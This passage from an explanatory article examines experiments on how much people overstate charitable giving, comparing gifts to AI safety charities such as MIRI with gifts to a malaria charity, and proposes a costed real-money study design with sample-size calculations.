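|---|---|---|
| **Choice between two charities** | | |
| Share of donors who chose this kind | 84.7% | 15.3% |
| Average gift among donors | 51.5p | 45.6p |
| **One charity on offer** | | |
| Share of people who gave | 36.3% | 22.8% |
| Average gift among donors | 26.6p | 20.6p |

In the choice between two charities, only 35.8% of participants gave anything, about half as many as the researchers had expected. About 5% of all participants gave to a probabilistic charity when they could choose one with a certain outcome instead, compared with 23% when a probabilistic charity was the only option. The sums at stake differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that AI safety charities may look much less popular beside a malaria charity than on their own. Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes put more weight on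 the single-charity results. In the choice between two charities, someone who would be equally happy giving 25p to one or 10p to the other might pick at random, so the choice doesn't reliably reveal a preference.

The published results combine the three probabilistic charities, so the 22.8% is not MIRI's own figure. If between 15% and 30% of people gave to each of the other two, and each charity appeared equally often, MIRI's share could have been between about 8% and 38%. In a separate survey, 101 people rated how likely each charity's work was to succeed. MIRI scored 4.15 out of 10, close to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (4.09) and the Center for Health Security (4.30), and well below the Against Malaria Foundation (7.36). This is a weak reason to think MIRI's share wasn't far from the average of the three.

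Somebody could find this out from the full data set, which the researchers deposited on the Open Science Framework, a public archive. About 200 people will have seen MIRI in the single-charity choice, enough for a margin of error of about six percentage points.

Numeracy, optimism and attitudes to risk hardly predicted who gave to which kind of charity, but purely altruistic donors, who made up 12% of the sample, were relatively more willing than others to give to a probabilistic charity when it was the only one on offer. The researchers also explained to some participants why a small chance of a very large benefit can be worth paying for, but too few people donated to show whether this worked.

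The experiment had no comparable group that made only imaginary gifts, so it can't show how much people overstate their willingness to give to MIRI. AI was also far less prominent in the news when the experiment took place, before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

### Why real money can still mislead

A fundraiser shouldn't conclude from this experiment that a quarter of British adults would donate to an AI safety charity if it asked them.

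Participants earned the money by filling in questionnaires, but it was still a windfall, because they had owned it for only a few minutes and hadn't planned to spend it on anything.

They also couldn't avoid the request. Every participant had to make a choice before continuing, whereas most people can delete a charity's email or never open it.

*The sums were small*, at less than £1. People may give away 50p without much thought but think hard about £50. In the sharing experiments by Brañas-Garza and colleagues, real money made people more selfish when they had £5 to share, but not when they had £1.

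Participants may also have guessed the study's purpose. Someone who fills in an empathy questionnaire and then sees a charity could suspect that the researchers hope for a donation, and give more as a result. But people who take surveys to earn money may be keener than most to keep a bonus, so a survey could also understate generosity.

Even the cheques in the crane study were an imperfect benchmark. About 33% of people replied to the hypothetical question but only 24% replied to the real request, perhaps because some who didn't want to pay threw the letter away. If everyone who didn't reply counts as giving nothing, the hypothetical average is 4.5 times the real one, instead of 3.3 times.

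### How many people a study needs

Real donations are rare, so studies that measure them need large samples. To compare two groups, researchers need roughly this many people in each:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true shares who act in each group. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no real difference (5% significance). The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (80% power). To tell a donor rate of 2% from one of 3%, the sum is

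7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0291) / 0.0001 ≈ 3,800

| Difference to detect | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 40% agree, against 45% | 1,500 |
| 2% donate, against 3% | 3,800 |
| 0.2% donate, against 0.3% | 39,000 |

An increase from 2% to 3% means 50% more donors, which any charity would want to know about. Yet a poll of 1,000 people, split into two groups of 500, would detect it only about one time in six. If each response costs $2, the study of agreement costs $6,000 and the study of 2% and 3% donor rates costs $15,200, which helps explain why researchers so often measure only attitudes. The sample in the last row is too large for most surveys, but ControlAI's mailing list of more than 200,000 people would be long enough.

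### A study for AI safety

The following design would measure how much people overstate their giving to AI safety, and would cost about $56,000 before the survey company's fees. In 2025, Coefficient Giving committed more than that to the field every hour and a half, on average.

1. Researchers recruit 8,000 American adults for a study of charities and ask permission to contact them later and check their answers against donation records.
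2. Participants read about an AI safety charity and a well-known cancer charity, one after the other in random order. After each description, they divide $10 between themselves and that charity.
3. For a random half, the $10 is imaginary. For the other half it is real, and the researchers carry out one of the two decisions, chosen at random. The software assigns people only after they have started the survey, so that nobody can decline to take part because the money is real.
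4. People in the imaginary group who give something rate from 1 to 10 how sure they are that they would really give that amount.
5. Eight weeks later, the AI safety charity emails 7,000 of the participants, chosen at random, and asks for a gift of their own money. The other 1,000 get no email. The charity's records show who gives in the following month.

Because each $10 decision is separate, a gift to the cancer charity doesn't use up the money for AI safety. The email avoids several weaknesses of bonus experiments, because people can ignore it and any gift they make is their own money.

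| Comparison | What it would identify |
|---|---|
| Imaginary and real gifts to the AI safety charity | The level gap when the money is a bonus |
| That gap and the same gap for the cancer charity | Whether people overstate more for AI safety than for a familiar cause |
| Imaginary gifts, corrected at each certainty cutoff, and real gifts | The cutoff that later surveys on AI safety should use |
| Each person's imaginary gift and their later gift | The prediction gap |
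| Real bonus gifts and the same people's later gifts | How far a bonus experiment overstates ordinary giving |
| People who got the email and people who didn't | The effect of being asked |

Researchers should choose the certainty cutoff using half of the sample and test it on the other half, which would avoid the circularity in the crane study. They should also check the first decision separately, because the first charity may affect how people see the second.

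With 4,000 people in each group, the study could detect a level gap of about three percentage points if roughly 40% give. A difference between the two charities' gaps is harder to detect, and would have to be about six points if the study used only first decisions.

The email would bring in few gifts, but a few could be enough to show whether people who said they would give are more likely to donate. Of the 4,000 people in the imaginary group, 3,500 would get the email. Suppose 1,400 of them had said they would give some of the $10, and 1% of these later donated, compared with 0.2% of the other 2,100. The study would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting that difference, which is about 14 donors against four. If none of the 7,000 people who got the email gave anything, researchers could be fairly confident that fewer than one in 2,000 people would respond to such a request.
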